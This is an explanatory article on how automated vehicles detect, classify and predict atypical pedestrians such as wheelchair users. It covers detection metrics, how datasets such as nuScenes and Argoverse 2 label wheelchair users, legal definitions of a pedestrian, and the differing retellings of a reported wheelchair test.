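# Wheelchair users, costumed people and other atypical pedestrians in automated driving

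## How an automated vehicle decides that something is a person

Automated vehicles detect pedestrians using models trained on camera images and laser scans in which annotators have marked and labelled each object. Most of the people in this training data are upright adults on foot. An atypical pedestrian is someone whose shape, attached objects, posture or motion differs from that majority, such as a wheelchair user, a person pushing a bicycle or cart, a person in a costume or a person lying in the road. Vehicles must avoid these people even though they are rare in most datasets.

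Some people in manual wheelchairs travel backward, pushing off the ground with their feet, so a driverless car may encounter someone heading for a pedestrian crossing while facing away from it. Many people with hemiplegia, a weakness or paralysis of one side of the body that often follows a stroke, propel a wheelchair with the arm and leg of the unaffected side, according to Veeva's trial record *The influence of seat height on hemiplegic pattern propulsion of manual wheelchairs*. That trial measured both forward and backward propulsion. *Effect of seat height on manual wheelchair foot propulsion*, by Heinrichs, Kirby and colleagues, included a separate part on wheeling backward on a soft surface. Writing about automated driving also often uses a wheelchair user traveling backward as an example, because of one widely repeated report of a test.

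### From sensors to steering

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each sensor on a driverless taxi contributes. Lidar, which times laser pulses, gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras help the car interpret the scene by capturing details such as the text of a sign or the colour of a light. Radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. A seated person is shorter than a standing one, so fewer laser pulses land on them and a parked car hides more of them. Sparse lidar returns make recognition harder. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) note in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* that even humans struggle to find a pushchair in a lidar scan.

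A model called the detector then turns the sensor data into boxes, each with a location, a class (pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle and so on) and a confidence score. The software drops boxes that score below some threshold. For the person rolling backward, the danger at this step is that the detector produces a box with a low score or no box at all.

Classification usually comes from the same model at the same moment, but it is a separate task. If the list of classes has no entry for wheelchair users, "pedestrian" is the best label available, and "cyclist" is a plausible wrong one because a cyclist is also seated and on wheels. Design choices that suit typical pedestrians can also make wheelchair users harder to classify. CenterPoint, a lidar detector that many researchers use as a baseline, groups pedestrians with traffic cones because both are tall and thin, as Ma and colleagues describe, but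 someone in a wheelchair is neither tall nor thin. Within such a group, a clean-up step keeps the highest-scoring of any overlapping boxes and deletes the rest. Since rare classes get lower scores on average, the box for the common class tends to be kept.

Tracking then links the boxes from successive moments into one moving object. This can correct a brief failure, because the vehicle's sensors detect the same person many times as it approaches. But if the class flips between "pedestrian" and "cyclist", a badly designed tracker may discard the object's history and start again, as happened before the fatal Uber crash of 2018. A person moving backward can also cause tracking errors, because the body faces 180 degrees away from the direction of travel.

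That disagreement matters most in trajectory prediction, the forecast of where each road user will be over the next few seconds. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) presents driving datasets in which a model gets five seconds of each track (location, heading, velocity and category) and has to forecast the next six. The five categories of moving road user are vehicle, bus, pedestrian, cyclist and motorcyclist, so a wheelchair user has to be labelled as one of these.

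If a wheelchair user rolls backward toward the road at one metre per second, they will be three metres closer to it after three seconds. A predictor that expects people to move in the direction they face would place them three metres farther away instead. This six-metre error is dangerous because it puts the person farther from the road than they are. A simple predictor that only extends the current velocity would get this case right. The risk lies with models that have learned from many walkers that people move in the direction they face.

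Body posture is usually a useful cue. A Communications of the ACM profile of Dariu Gavrila describes a self-driving vehicle that his group at Delft University of Technology demonstrated in 2019. The vehicle judges from a crossing pedestrian's posture whether they have noticed it, and steers around them if they have not and show no sign of stopping. Such a vehicle could correctly infer from the posture of a wheelchair user moving backward that the person has not noticed it, or wrongly infer that the person is leaving. Gavrila called prediction perhaps the most difficult step, and said that his group had solved it for one clearly visible pedestrian. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes the remaining difficulty partly to the variety of traffic scenes, the interactions between road users and the limits on computing time.

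Last, the planner chooses a path. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies each path before the car follows it and, according to the company, blocks paths that risk a collision. Waymo links this check to the objects, attributes and road elements that its model outputs. If those outputs omit a person or include a wrong forecast for them, the error therefore seems to weaken both the plan and the check.

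Real systems blur these steps. Waymo has moved from many specialised modules, including one for pedestrian detection, to a few large models, though its current design still produces explicit objects and forecasts. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, using single networks that take in raw sensor data and output steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo, which competes with these companies, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems of this kind do not meet its safety bar. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* says the contrast is exaggerated, since Waymo's design also includes a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, similar to what its rivals describe. A single network can still fail to react to a person, react as if to something else, or misjudge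 where the person is going, but it is harder for outsiders to tell which of these happened.

### Missed, misclassed or mispredicted

People often run these failures together under "the car didn't recognise the wheelchair user". They have different causes and call for different repairs.

In a missed detection, the vehicle has no usable record of the person and will brake only by luck or because another part of the system registers an obstacle. In a misclassification, the vehicle detects the person but assigns the wrong label, and the severity of the error depends on the label. Ma and colleagues argue that labeling a child as an adult is far better than missing the child, and also better than labeling the child as a car, and they built a metric that gives partial credit on this basis. For a wheelchair user, the label "pedestrian" is nearly harmless, whereas the label of a stationary object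 could cause the predictor to forecast no movement. In a misprediction, the vehicle locates and labels the person correctly but forecasts their movement incorrectly. Detection benchmarks cannot reveal this error because they do not evaluate forecasts.

A detector can be much better at finding people than at classifying them. In tests by Ma and colleagues on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, CenterPoint located 95.5 per cent of people in the broad pedestrian group when confusing one class in the group with another did not count as an error. Yet the same type of detector scored 0.1 out of 100 on the class "child" in average precision, a measure explained below. It drew boxes around nearly all the people but reliably labelled almost none of the children as "child". The 95.5 per cent needs some caution, because lidar detectors that reach such high figures also produce many false alarms. A vehicle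 that raised its threshold to suppress them would also miss some people.

### What makes a pedestrian atypical

The kind of failure to expect depends on what is unusual about the person. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2017), an early attempt to collect such cases, searched the web with phrases like "pedestrian fall" and gathered 951 images of scenes such as people tripping, children running in the road and people handling bicycles or umbrellas. These cases involve unusual postures, movements or objects, and costumes add unusual outlines.

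A costume changes a person's outline and surface but leaves their walk more or less human. Lidar still detects a solid shape of about the right size, so a vehicle with lidar is more likely to misclassify the person than to miss them. A system that relies on cameras alone has less information and may miss the person altogether. If the system classifies the person correctly, it should predict their movement about as well as anyone else's.

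Attached objects, such as a wheelchair, a bicycle or a loaded cart, mainly increase the risk of misclassification, because the detector has to assign one label to a person and an object that overlap. Ma and colleagues found that detectors confuse adults with the children and pushchairs beside them. Such errors also affect prediction. If the detector classifies someone pushing a bicycle across the lane as a cyclist, the predictor may expect cycling speed and a path along the lane.

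Unusual posture is the type of difference most likely to make the detector miss a person entirely. Someone lying in the road is low and flat, returns few lidar points, and looks more like debris than a tall, thin pedestrian. Sitting and crouching cause milder versions of the same problem. Unusual motion doesn't necessarily affect detection. The system may correctly locate and label someone who is walking erratically or backward, but wrongly predict where they will go.

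These pairings are expectations based on how the steps work, and a particular system may not follow them. The wheelchair user at the crossing combines three of the four: an attached object, a seated posture and backward motion. A test that records only that the car failed to stop for such a person cannot show which of the three caused the failure.

### The numbers in which researchers report failure

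A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that a model attaches to its output. If the threshold is 0.4, the system discards a box marked "pedestrian, 0.35", even when the box contains a pedestrian.

Calibration is how closely such scores match how often the outputs are right. Of 100 boxes that score 0.8, about 80 should contain the object named in the label; if only 60 do, the model is overconfident. Papers on detectors do not always use the word in this sense. Ma and colleagues "calibrate" by dividing the model's raw output for each class by a constant before converting it to a score, but they tune the constant to improve detection results and say they do not aim at true probabilities.

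Miss rate is the share of labelled people that a detector fails to find at a stated threshold, so 30 missed out of 100 gives 0.30. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, counted a person as missed when the detector's box overlapped the labelled box by less than half. To measure the miss rate for children alone, he set the scoring program to ignore adults, whether or not the detector found them. All of the 24 best detectors he compared missed children more often than adults, on average 1.4 times as often. About 41 of the 589 people in his test set (7 per cent) were children, so a single child changes the miss rate for children by more than two percentage points.

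"Miss rate" means something different in forecasting. Wilson and colleagues count a miss when none of a model's forecasts ends within two metres of where the road user actually ended up, a distance that can separate the kerb from the middle of a lane. They found much smaller errors for pedestrians than for vehicles, because pedestrians move slowly, but warned that a small error about a pedestrian can often be more critical than a large one about a car.

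Average precision (AP) combines false alarms and misses. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of labelled people it finds. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually costs precision. AP averages precision over the whole range of recall:

$$AP = \frac{1}{101}\sum_{r} p(r)$$

Here *r* runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and *p(r)* is the detector's highest precision at recall *r* or higher. Suppose there are four people and the detector draws four boxes, which are right, right, wrong and right in descending order of score. Then *p(r)* is 1 up to a recall of one half, 0.75 from there to three quarters, and 0 beyond that, because the detector misses one person. The AP is about 0.69, or 69 on the 100-point scale that papers commonly use.

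AP penalises wrong labels as well as missed objects, so a child labelled as an adult counts as a miss for "child" and a false alarm for "adult". A low AP on a rare class can therefore come from either failure. To separate the two, Ma and colleagues replaced their camera detector's output with perfect, hand-labelled boxes and left the lidar detector unchanged. The average score on the rarest classes rose from 29.2 to 73.6. Evidently, the lidar detector had already located most of those objects, but they had been mislabelled.

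### How a good average hides a bad result

A hypothetical test set contains 9,900 pedestrians who are walking and 100 who use wheelchairs. If a detector misses 3 per cent of the walkers (297 people) and 60 per cent of the wheelchair users (60 people), its overall miss rate is 3.6 per cent. That rate would be 3.0 per cent if the detector missed 3 per cent of both groups, and 4.0 per cent if it missed every wheelchair user. A reader could easily take this difference of one percentage point for noise.

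Calibration can hide poor performance on a small group in the same way. Suppose a model gives 1,000 boxes a score of 0.9, and 980 of them are of walkers and 20 are of wheelchair users. If 891 of the walker boxes and 9 of the wheelchair-user boxes are correct, then 900 of the 1,000 are correct and the model looks perfectly calibrated, even though a score of 0.9 means only a 45 per cent chance of being correct for wheelchair users.

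The standard nuScenes benchmark merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into one pedestrian class made up mostly of adults. When Ma and colleagues scored the groups separately, their best system had an average precision of 89.2 on adults, 63.9 on construction workers, 32.1 on children and 16.1 on police officers.

A separate class for wheelchairs does not solve the problem if readers look only at the mean score across classes. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection*, compared lidar detectors on the 26 classes of Argoverse 2. The detector with the highest mean, 42.6, scored 75.9 on pedestrians but 7.8 on wheelchairs. If it had scored zero on wheelchairs, its mean would have dropped by only 0.3, and it would still have matched or beaten every detector in the comparison from other teams. FSDv2 had a lower mean, 37.6,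 but its wheelchair score of 17.1 was more than twice that of the top-ranked detector.

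## How laws, datasets and safety specifications define a pedestrian

Argoverse 2 has a score for wheelchairs only because its designers gave them their own class. Few driving datasets do this, and nuScenes, one of the most widely used, labels wheelchairs but leaves them out of its detection benchmark. These choices amount to written definitions of a pedestrian. Dataset designers write them to tell annotators what to draw a box around, while lawmakers write the definitions in vehicle codes to settle rights and duties on the road. Safety engineers also need a definition, because they cannot check whether a pedestrian detector works without knowing what it should detect.

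### Who counts as a pedestrian in law

The full definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 130 Pedestrian* is "Any person afoot or in a wheelchair." A wheelchair user in New York is therefore a pedestrian regardless of which way they face or how they move the chair.

Section 467 of California's vehicle code defines a pedestrian as a person who is afoot, or who uses an electric personal assistive mobility device or any human-powered conveyance "other than a bicycle" (FindLaw, *California Code, Vehicle Code*, 2025). A manual wheelchair is a human-powered conveyance, so someone in one who rolls backward toward a crossing by pushing with their feet is a pedestrian. A separate clause covers the operator of a powered wheelchair who "by reason of physical disability, is otherwise unable to move about as a pedestrian".

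The legal status of a powered wheelchair in California therefore depends on who is sitting in it. Section 415, in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2026), defines a motor vehicle as a self-propelled vehicle and exempts wheelchairs on the same condition about the operator's disability. If someone who walks without difficulty borrows a friend's powered wheelchair, the exemption does not seem to apply. A camera would record much the same image either way, so an automated vehicle cannot apply this rule from sensor data. It does not need to, because it must avoid hitting the person in either case.

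Neither section mentions a person pushing a bicycle. That person is most naturally read as a pedestrian, since they are on foot and the bicycle exception concerns people who use one as a conveyance. Some local codes are more detailed. The City of Portland's definition of a pedestrian includes a person afoot, the operator of a pushcart, a wheelchair user, "a baby in a carriage" and anyone riding a bicycle with wheels under 14 inches in diameter. A detector would presumably label that rider a cyclist.

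People on the ground fit these definitions badly. Someone lying in the road is not "afoot" in any ordinary sense, but it would be odd to say that a pedestrian stops being one by falling. Justia's *Jermane v. Forfar* concerns a man who was crossing a street face down on a four-wheel scooter, pushing it with one foot, when the California code of 1948 applied. The trial judge told the jury that the man did not have the legal position of a pedestrian, and the man challenged that instruction on appeal.

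Courts have time to hear evidence about a person's disability or how a scooter was moving, whereas a detector has only sensor data and a fraction of a second. Because legal definitions depend on facts about the person rather than on appearance, dataset designers could not have copied them into their annotation instructions.

### Label rules in four driving datasets

Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) created *CityPersons* by labelling about 35,000 people in 5,000 street images from an earlier dataset, Cityscapes. They sorted people into pedestrians (walking, running or standing), riders, sitting persons, and other persons in unusual postures. The standard evaluation counts only pedestrians and ignores everyone else. The dataset has no wheelchair class. The Cityscapes definitions class wheelchair users as riders and someone pushing a bicycle as an ordinary person. An annotator might instead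 have labelled a wheelchair user a "sitting person", but the evaluation would ignore them under either label.

The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020) describes 23 labelled classes, including wheelchairs, strollers and "personal mobility" devices such as scooters. It maps these three to "void" for both the detection and tracking challenges. The designers say they merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which left ten classes for detection.

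Rarity alone does not explain why the nuScenes benchmark excludes wheelchair users. A summary of the dataset, *data card nuScenes*, lists 503 wheelchair boxes, 1,072 stroller boxes and 395 personal mobility boxes, against 208,240 for adults. But it also lists only 2,066 boxes for children, 9,161 for construction workers and 727 for police officers. Those three classes also fall short of 10,000 and are scored only because they were merged into the pedestrian class. The designers could have merged in wheelchair users too, since the dataset already labels them human.pedestrian.wheelchair. One plausible reason they did not is that the benchmark also scores the size and orientation of each box, and adding wheelchair users, whose boxes have different proportions from those of people walking, would have made the class less uniform.

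The box count also overstates the number of people, because nuScenes annotators labelled each scene twice a second. A wheelchair user who stays in view for ten seconds produces 20 boxes, so 503 boxes could come from about 25 people. Dividing the card's lidar points by its boxes gives about 24 points per wheelchair box and 10 per adult box. This suggests that lidar could register the labelled wheelchairs, but it does not mean that wheelchair users are easier to see, because the chair itself reflects some of the pulses and many of the adults may have been far away or partly hidden.

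*nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on the dataset's design, criticises the older KITTI benchmark because researchers mostly compared results on cars and neglected rare classes. To avoid this, nuScenes used a single leaderboard with a score averaged over ten classes. Each class has equal weight, however rare it is, so traffic cones count as much as pedestrians, but wheelchairs are not among the ten. Similarly, the lidar segmentation task, in which a model assigns a class to every laser point, scores only 16 classes, although up to 32 are labelled.

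Wilson and colleagues designed Argoverse 2 partly to evaluate the detection of strollers and wheelchairs, which they said earlier datasets did not allow. They made sure that 26 of their 30 classes had at least 6,000 boxes each. The first *Argoverse* (2019) had 15 classes, only three of which were scored, by their count. But 6,000 boxes may represent few people, because the annotators labelled 15-second scenes ten times a second. One object can therefore supply 150 boxes, and 40 objects could supply 6,000. The team also picked scenes by hand for under-represented objects, so the dataset cannot show how often wheelchair users appear on a typical street.

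Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* defines a pedestrian as a person who is not driving or riding a vehicle, and who may be "walking, standing, sitting, prone, etc." This explicitly covers people lying in the road, which none of the vehicle codes above does. A bicyclist must be "actively riding", so a person walking a bicycle is labelled as a pedestrian, and the bicycle gets a separate box. A wheelchair is defined as a wheeled chair for someone who cannot walk because of illness, injury or disability. As in California law, the definition depends on the user, but annotators presumably had to judge by the chair's appearance. The wheelchair class also includes slow seated scooters, so a detector's score on it partly measures how well it detects mobility scooters.

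The definitions don't specify the class of a wheelchair's occupant. The occupant could be labelled as a pedestrian, since that class includes seated people, or as a "wheeled rider", someone carried by a wheeled device, or a single wheelchair box could enclose both chair and occupant. The choice affects how to interpret the wide gap between pedestrian and wheelchair scores that Liu and colleagues reported. If occupants have separate pedestrian boxes, a detector may have found many of the people while missing the chairs. If one box covers both, a low wheelchair score is much more worrying because the detector may be missing the people too.

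The Waymo Open Dataset has the coarsest scheme of the four. It provides 3D boxes only for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. Its label specification treats people on kick scooters and skateboards as pedestrians, gives a child in a stroller a separate box, and excludes a pushed bicycle from the pedestrian's box. Waymo's finer set of segmentation classes includes tree trunks and construction cones but has no class for wheelchairs or strollers.

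| Dataset | Wheelchair user | Seated or lying person | Stroller | Person walking a bicycle | Numbers and scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | No class; a rider in Cityscapes | "Sitting person" or "other person" | No class | Pedestrian | About 35,000 people; only pedestrians count, the rest carry an ignore label |
| nuScenes | Wheelchair | Pedestrian, with a posture attribute | Stroller | Pedestrian, plus a bicycle box | 503 wheelchair and 1,072 stroller boxes, all void; the merged pedestrian class counts |
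| Argoverse 2 | Wheelchair for the chair; occupant's class left open | Pedestrian | Stroller | Pedestrian, plus a bicycle box | At least 6,000 boxes in each of these classes; all count |
| Waymo Open Dataset | No class; pedestrian is the nearest | Pedestrian | No class; the child is a pedestrian | Pedestrian; box excludes the bicycle | No separate figures; all pedestrians count |

A coarse scheme is not necessarily worse for the people concerned. If Waymo's annotators label wheelchair users as pedestrians, a detector trained on those labels learns to classify them as people to avoid. But nobody can look up how well it detects them, because their results are included in the average for all pedestrians.

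Fairness research inherits the gaps in the datasets it uses. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Road Users by Addressing Class Imbalance*, Katare, Noguero and colleagues (2025) write that people with impaired mobility are still especially under-represented in driving datasets. Their own study uses the pedestrian, cyclist and motorcyclist classes of nuScenes, so it cannot show anything about wheelchair users.

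Researchers who need separate classes for mobility aids have had to collect their own data. Mammeri, Siddiqui and Zhao, in *VRU-Net* (2024), used fixed cameras at Canadian road intersections and labelled wheelchairs, strollers, mobility scooters and other mobility aids separately. They made about 30 altered copies of each image by flipping, scaling, rotating and recolouring it. Their 1,608 wheelchair examples, about three times the nuScenes total, therefore probably come from about 50 originals, and their 93 mobility scooters from about three. Their scheme has no pedestrian class, so an ordinary pedestrian is part of the background.

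Companies may use finer labels in private. *Pedestrians With Objects* (Bagwell, Das and O'Neal, 2021), a patent application for the robotaxi developer Zoox, treats detecting people who are pushing strollers or carts, or carrying umbrellas, as a separate problem. The application does not show that Zoox uses the method on the road, but it is a reason not to assume that a commercial vehicle has the same classes as a public dataset.

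### What an ignore label does to the score

A scoring program normally penalises a detector for both misses and false alarms. An ignore label suspends both penalties for one object, so the score stays the same whether or not the detector finds it.

Suppose a test set contains 100 people on foot and five wheelchair users. Detectors A and B each find 90 of the people on foot and raise no false alarms elsewhere. A also draws a "pedestrian" box around every wheelchair user, while B misses all five. A is the safer detector, but the label rule determines whether its score reflects this.

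| Rule for wheelchair users | A: recall | A: precision | B: recall | B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as pedestrians | 90.5% | 100% | 85.7% | 100% |
| Carry an ignore label | 90% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Removed from the labels | 90% | 94.7% | 90% | 100% |

The two detectors tie under the ignore rule. If the benchmark removes the labels, A scores lower because its five good boxes match no label and count as false alarms.

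The public scoring code for the nuScenes detection challenge removes annotated boxes treated as "void", including those for wheelchair users, before it compares detections with annotations. If a detector recognises a wheelchair user as a pedestrian, the detection is therefore scored as a false alarm unless its box matches another pedestrian nearby. Wheelchairs are too rare in the dataset for this to change the leaderboard rankings, but it slightly discourages detecting their users as pedestrians. By contrast, the benchmark ignores detections of bicycles in bike racks, because the annotators did not label those bicycles individually.

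Ignore labels are useful because annotators often cannot tell how many people are in a distant crowd, and penalising a detector for a different count would add noise to the score. An average precision based on 25 people would also be unstable. That is a fair argument against giving wheelchairs a separate score in nuScenes, but not against counting wheelchair users as pedestrians.

### What a detector learns from the same rule

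The benchmark's scoring rules matter more because developers often train detectors on the same classes. During training, a detector assigns scores to many locations in the scene. The training procedure raises the pedestrian score where the labels show a pedestrian and lowers it where they show nothing.

If wheelchair users count as pedestrians, the detector learns to find them. If the training procedure skips them, the detector's response to wheelchair users depends on how closely they resemble the pedestrians it learned from. Zhang and colleagues trained their own detector in roughly this way, by not using ignore regions as examples of background. But if the developer deletes the labels, the procedure treats wheelchair users as background and lowers the pedestrian score wherever they appear.

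Developers can easily delete labels by accident. MMDetection3D, a library for training 3D detectors, has a *nuscenes dataset* module that translates the dataset's detailed labels into the benchmark's shorter list, so that human.pedestrian.adult becomes "pedestrian". A label with no equivalent on the list, such as the one for wheelchairs, produces no training target, and a developer who uses the standard settings may never notice that wheelchairs were in the data. *nuScenes* avoided this problem for bike racks by filtering out the laser points inside them before training its lidar baseline, but its supplement describes no such step for wheelchairs.

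It is unclear how much detection suffers when wheelchair users are treated as background in training. Wheelchairs make up 0.04 per cent of the boxes in nuScenes, and a few hundred misleading examples may barely affect a detector trained on over 200,000 adults. But many training methods give extra weight to confident mistakes, and a detector would confidently classify a seated person as a pedestrian, which counts as a mistake if that person is treated as background. To find out, one could train the same detector twice, once with wheelchair users merged into the pedestrian class and once with their labels deleted, and compare how often each version misses wheelchair users.

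### Can anyone specify "pedestrian"?

Better label rules would help, but some safety researchers doubt any set of rules could be complete. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, follows conventional software engineering, in which engineers specify what a component must do and then verify it against the specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argued that machine learning does not fit this process, because developers use it for functions such as perception that they cannot fully specify. Rahimi, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Requirements Specification for Machine-Learned Components*, used the pedestrian as their example of a concept that is hard to specify.

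Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. To verify a component, engineers need a specification that settles what the right output is for every input it may receive.
2. For a pedestrian detector, such a specification would have to separate all sensor data that contains a pedestrian from all sensor data that doesn't.
3. No list of observable features does this, because for any feature (upright, two legs, moving) there are pedestrians without it and other objects with it.
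4. A training set cannot take the place of the list, because it is a finite collection of examples and does not settle the cases it leaves out.

Engineers can therefore test a pedestrian detector but cannot verify it in the full sense the standard assumes. Four difficult cases help show which of these steps the conclusion most depends on.

A person in a box costume is a pedestrian under every definition in this section, since they are a human being on foot. The list of features fails because the detector receives a box with feet, or without feet if the costume is long enough. This supports the third premise, but it also shows that the problem is describing how pedestrians look, not vagueness about what they are.

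When someone pushes an empty wheelchair, the person is a pedestrian and the chair is an object, but dataset labels can blur this distinction. Argoverse 2 puts the chair in its wheelchair class whether or not anyone sits in it. In nuScenes, an empty chair gets a label that begins with "human" because there is no other class for wheelchairs. A designer could fix this by adding a sentence to the labeling instructions, so the case is weak evidence that "pedestrian" is hard to define. Detectors may still have trouble distinguishing occupied wheelchairs from empty ones, and the safe policy would be to treat every wheelchair as occupied.

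Datasets differ on how to label mannequins. Annotators for nuScenes are instructed to label them as adults, while CityPersons puts them in ignore regions along with statues, posters and reflections. The nuScenes label is false but sensible for driving, because a mannequin and a person at the kerb can look identical from 40 metres, and a vehicle should probably slow down for either. Engineers could specify a detector that responds to anything that might be a person, and accept some needless braking, without defining exactly what counts as a person.

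A person under a blanket on the road is the hardest of the four cases. They are human and prone, so they count as a pedestrian in Argoverse 2. The sensors may register only a low heap of cloth. If a heap with no person under it would produce the same data, no specification or amount of training could distinguish the two. The vehicle has to avoid the heap because of what it might contain, or because it is too big to drive over. Engineers can write that requirement without the word "pedestrian", and class-agnostic detection is an attempt to meet it.

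The argument is right that no finite description of how pedestrians look will cover them all. It is less convincing as a claim that nobody can write a usable safety requirement, because a requirement can specify what the vehicle must not hit. But this shifts part of the difficulty to the vehicle, which must still determine which heaps, bags and shadows to brake for. Its forecast of where an object will go also depends on what the object is.

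Rahimi and colleagues proposed that engineers write out the concept of a pedestrian explicitly, drawing on widely accepted sources, and then compare the result with the training data to find gaps. For wheelchair users, a simple comparison of the texts is enough to reveal the gap, because the legal definitions include them and the nuScenes pedestrian class does not.

### The SMIRK reply: set a bound and test inside it

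Another reply to the argument is that engineers do not need to specify every possible pedestrian. They can state the conditions in which a system will operate (its operational design domain), describe the pedestrians it must handle there, and gather evidence within those limits. A safety case is a document that sets out such claims and the evidence for them.

*Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2023) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK, an open-source automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator and uses radar and a camera. The team deliberately limited the domain to a single simulated pedestrian on a rural road in daylight and clear weather. When the radar registers an object, a learned detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and a further check then rejects input that does not resemble the training data. Within this domain,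 "pedestrian" is manageable because the team can generate many variations of distance, speed and direction and measure how often the system handles them correctly.

This answers the fourth premise. The training data now has to represent only the people inside the bound, and the evidence shows how well it does so. The safety case also lets readers see what the claim covers, which a headline score does not.

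But SMIRK's simulated pedestrians are all adults and children on foot. The evidence for SMIRK therefore doesn't cover the cases that are harder to define, which include wheelchair users, people pushing bicycles or strollers, people in costumes and people lying on the ground. The check for unfamiliar input, which exists mainly to prevent needless braking, adds another risk. A wheelchair user would be unfamiliar input, so even if the detector recognised them as a pedestrian, the check might discard the detection and the car would not brake. This may be acceptable for an emergency brake that assists a human driver, who can still respond, but a driverless car has no such backup.

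A robotaxi company can exclude snow from its operational design domain because the car can detect snow and stop taking passengers until it clears. It cannot exclude wheelchair users in the same way. They have the same right to the crossing as anyone else, and the company cannot predict when they will appear. Withdrawing from service when they do would require the car to detect them reliably, which is the problem the exclusion was meant to avoid. On a public street, any definition of "pedestrian" therefore has to include them, and the safety case needs evidence about how detectors perform on people who use mobility aids.

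## The reported test of a wheelchair user moving backward

The widely repeated report of this test comes from an October 2018 essay by Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper et al., 2019), a report from the AI Now Institute at New York University, quotes her description.

Treviranus presented several learning models for automated vehicles with what she calls a capture of a friend who often propels herself backward in a wheelchair. All of them chose to run the friend over. Treviranus was told that the models were immature and not yet smart enough to recognise people in wheelchairs. When she came back to test "the smarter models", they ran the friend over "with greater confidence". She says she "can only presume" that the models had inferred from the average behaviour of wheelchairs that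 wheelchairs go in the opposite direction.

The models made decisions about recorded images, so nobody was in danger during the test. "Ran her over" means that a vehicle following those decisions would have driven into her. Treviranus could observe the decisions and, presumably, some score attached to them, but not what the models had learned about wheelchairs. In this version, she presents her account of what they had learned as a guess.

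### How the account changed between tellings

*Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (Treviranus, 2017), a two-page article for a Canadian transportation magazine, described a similar friend a year earlier, named Adam. He has cerebral palsy and pushes himself backward in his wheelchair with his feet. He is faster than most pedestrians, cranes his neck to see where he is going and sometimes seems to steer erratically. At intersections he risks having a well-meaning stranger grab the wheelchair, turn it around and push him back onto the sidewalk.

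The article reports no test. Treviranus only predicts that machines are unlikely to understand Adam any better than strangers do. She also announces a "race to the edge", in which universities and colleges would, starting that October, set secret tests for machine learning systems and publish the results.

Later accounts of the test date it earlier than this article. Treviranus's *We Count*, a talk given during the COVID-19 pandemic for a workshop of the web standards body W3C, places it in 2015. *Dr. Jutta Treviranus* (2026), a podcast interview by This is HCD, places it in 2013 and attributes it to a request from her Ministry of Transportation for a trial of systems that decide whether a vehicle should proceed, stop or turn at an intersection. An undated blog post by the education software company D2L quotes her as saying that she tested six models. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias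 in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022), a policy brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, also retells the test.

| Telling | The friend | Date of the test | Models | Result and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine article, 2017 | Adam, "he" | No test | None | Predicts that machines will misunderstand him |
| Essay, 2018 | "Her" | None in the quoted passage | Several | Greater confidence; presumes that the models expected the opposite direction |
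| Company blog, undated | "Someone" | None | Six | "Much greater confidence" after more data |
| Workshop talk, pandemic | "Her" | 2015 | Several | Greater confidence; states that the data caused it |
| Policy brief, 2022 | "Her" | None | One | Did not recognise her as a person, and proceeded |
| Podcast, 2026 | "Her" | 2013 | Several | Greater confidence, although developers had oversampled wheelchair data in some cases |

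If the test took place in 2013 or 2015, it is odd that Treviranus left it out of an article for transportation professionals about this danger. There could be an ordinary reason, such as a confidentiality agreement. She may also have misremembered the year, and the test could have been part of the race she announced in 2017. The change from "he" to "her" could mean that she has two such friends, or that she changed a detail for privacy.

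*Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019), which Treviranus co-wrote, describes an October 2018 workshop where a participant mentioned a wheelchair-using friend who moves backward with their feet. The passage calls recognising such people "a matter of life and death" but does not mention a test.

Each time Treviranus tells the story, she says that every model proceeded, that the developers wanted more data, and that the later models proceeded with more confidence. This consistency is some evidence for the story, but the accounts all come from one person. The AI Now report is not an independent source, since Whittaker and colleagues take the story from her essay and thank her for her edits.

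She offered her explanation as a presumption in 2018, but in the workshop talk she stated plainly that the data "gave them confidence that people in wheelchairs move forward". She said much the same in the 2026 podcast. She gave no further evidence for it in either the talk or the podcast.

Moura departs furthest from the others by saying that the system failed to recognise the friend as a person. Treviranus's own versions come closest to this when they mention the developers' excuse that their early models could not yet recognise wheelchair users, and someone retelling the story could easily report that excuse as a test result. The difference matters because the failure Moura describes calls for a better detector, whereas a system that detects a wheelchair user but wrongly predicts that she will roll away needs a better predictor. Moura's brief does call the evidence anecdotal, and Treviranus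 complained in the podcast that people have sometimes retold the story inaccurately.

### What is missing from the account

None of these versions identifies the model, developer or training set, reports any scores, or cites a published write-up of the test. Some of these omissions affect what the test could show, even if the account is entirely accurate.

The word "capture" could mean a still image or a video, though Whittaker and colleagues call it footage, which suggests video. A still image shows no motion, so "forward" would be the best guess about any wheelchair user in it, and a person would probably guess the same. The test is much more damning if the models received a video of someone visibly rolling into the road and still proceeded.

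"Confidence" is also ambiguous. It could mean the score for the decision to proceed, for the label "wheelchair" or for a forecast of her path. Only a score for the forecast would directly support the idea that the models had learned which direction wheelchairs move.

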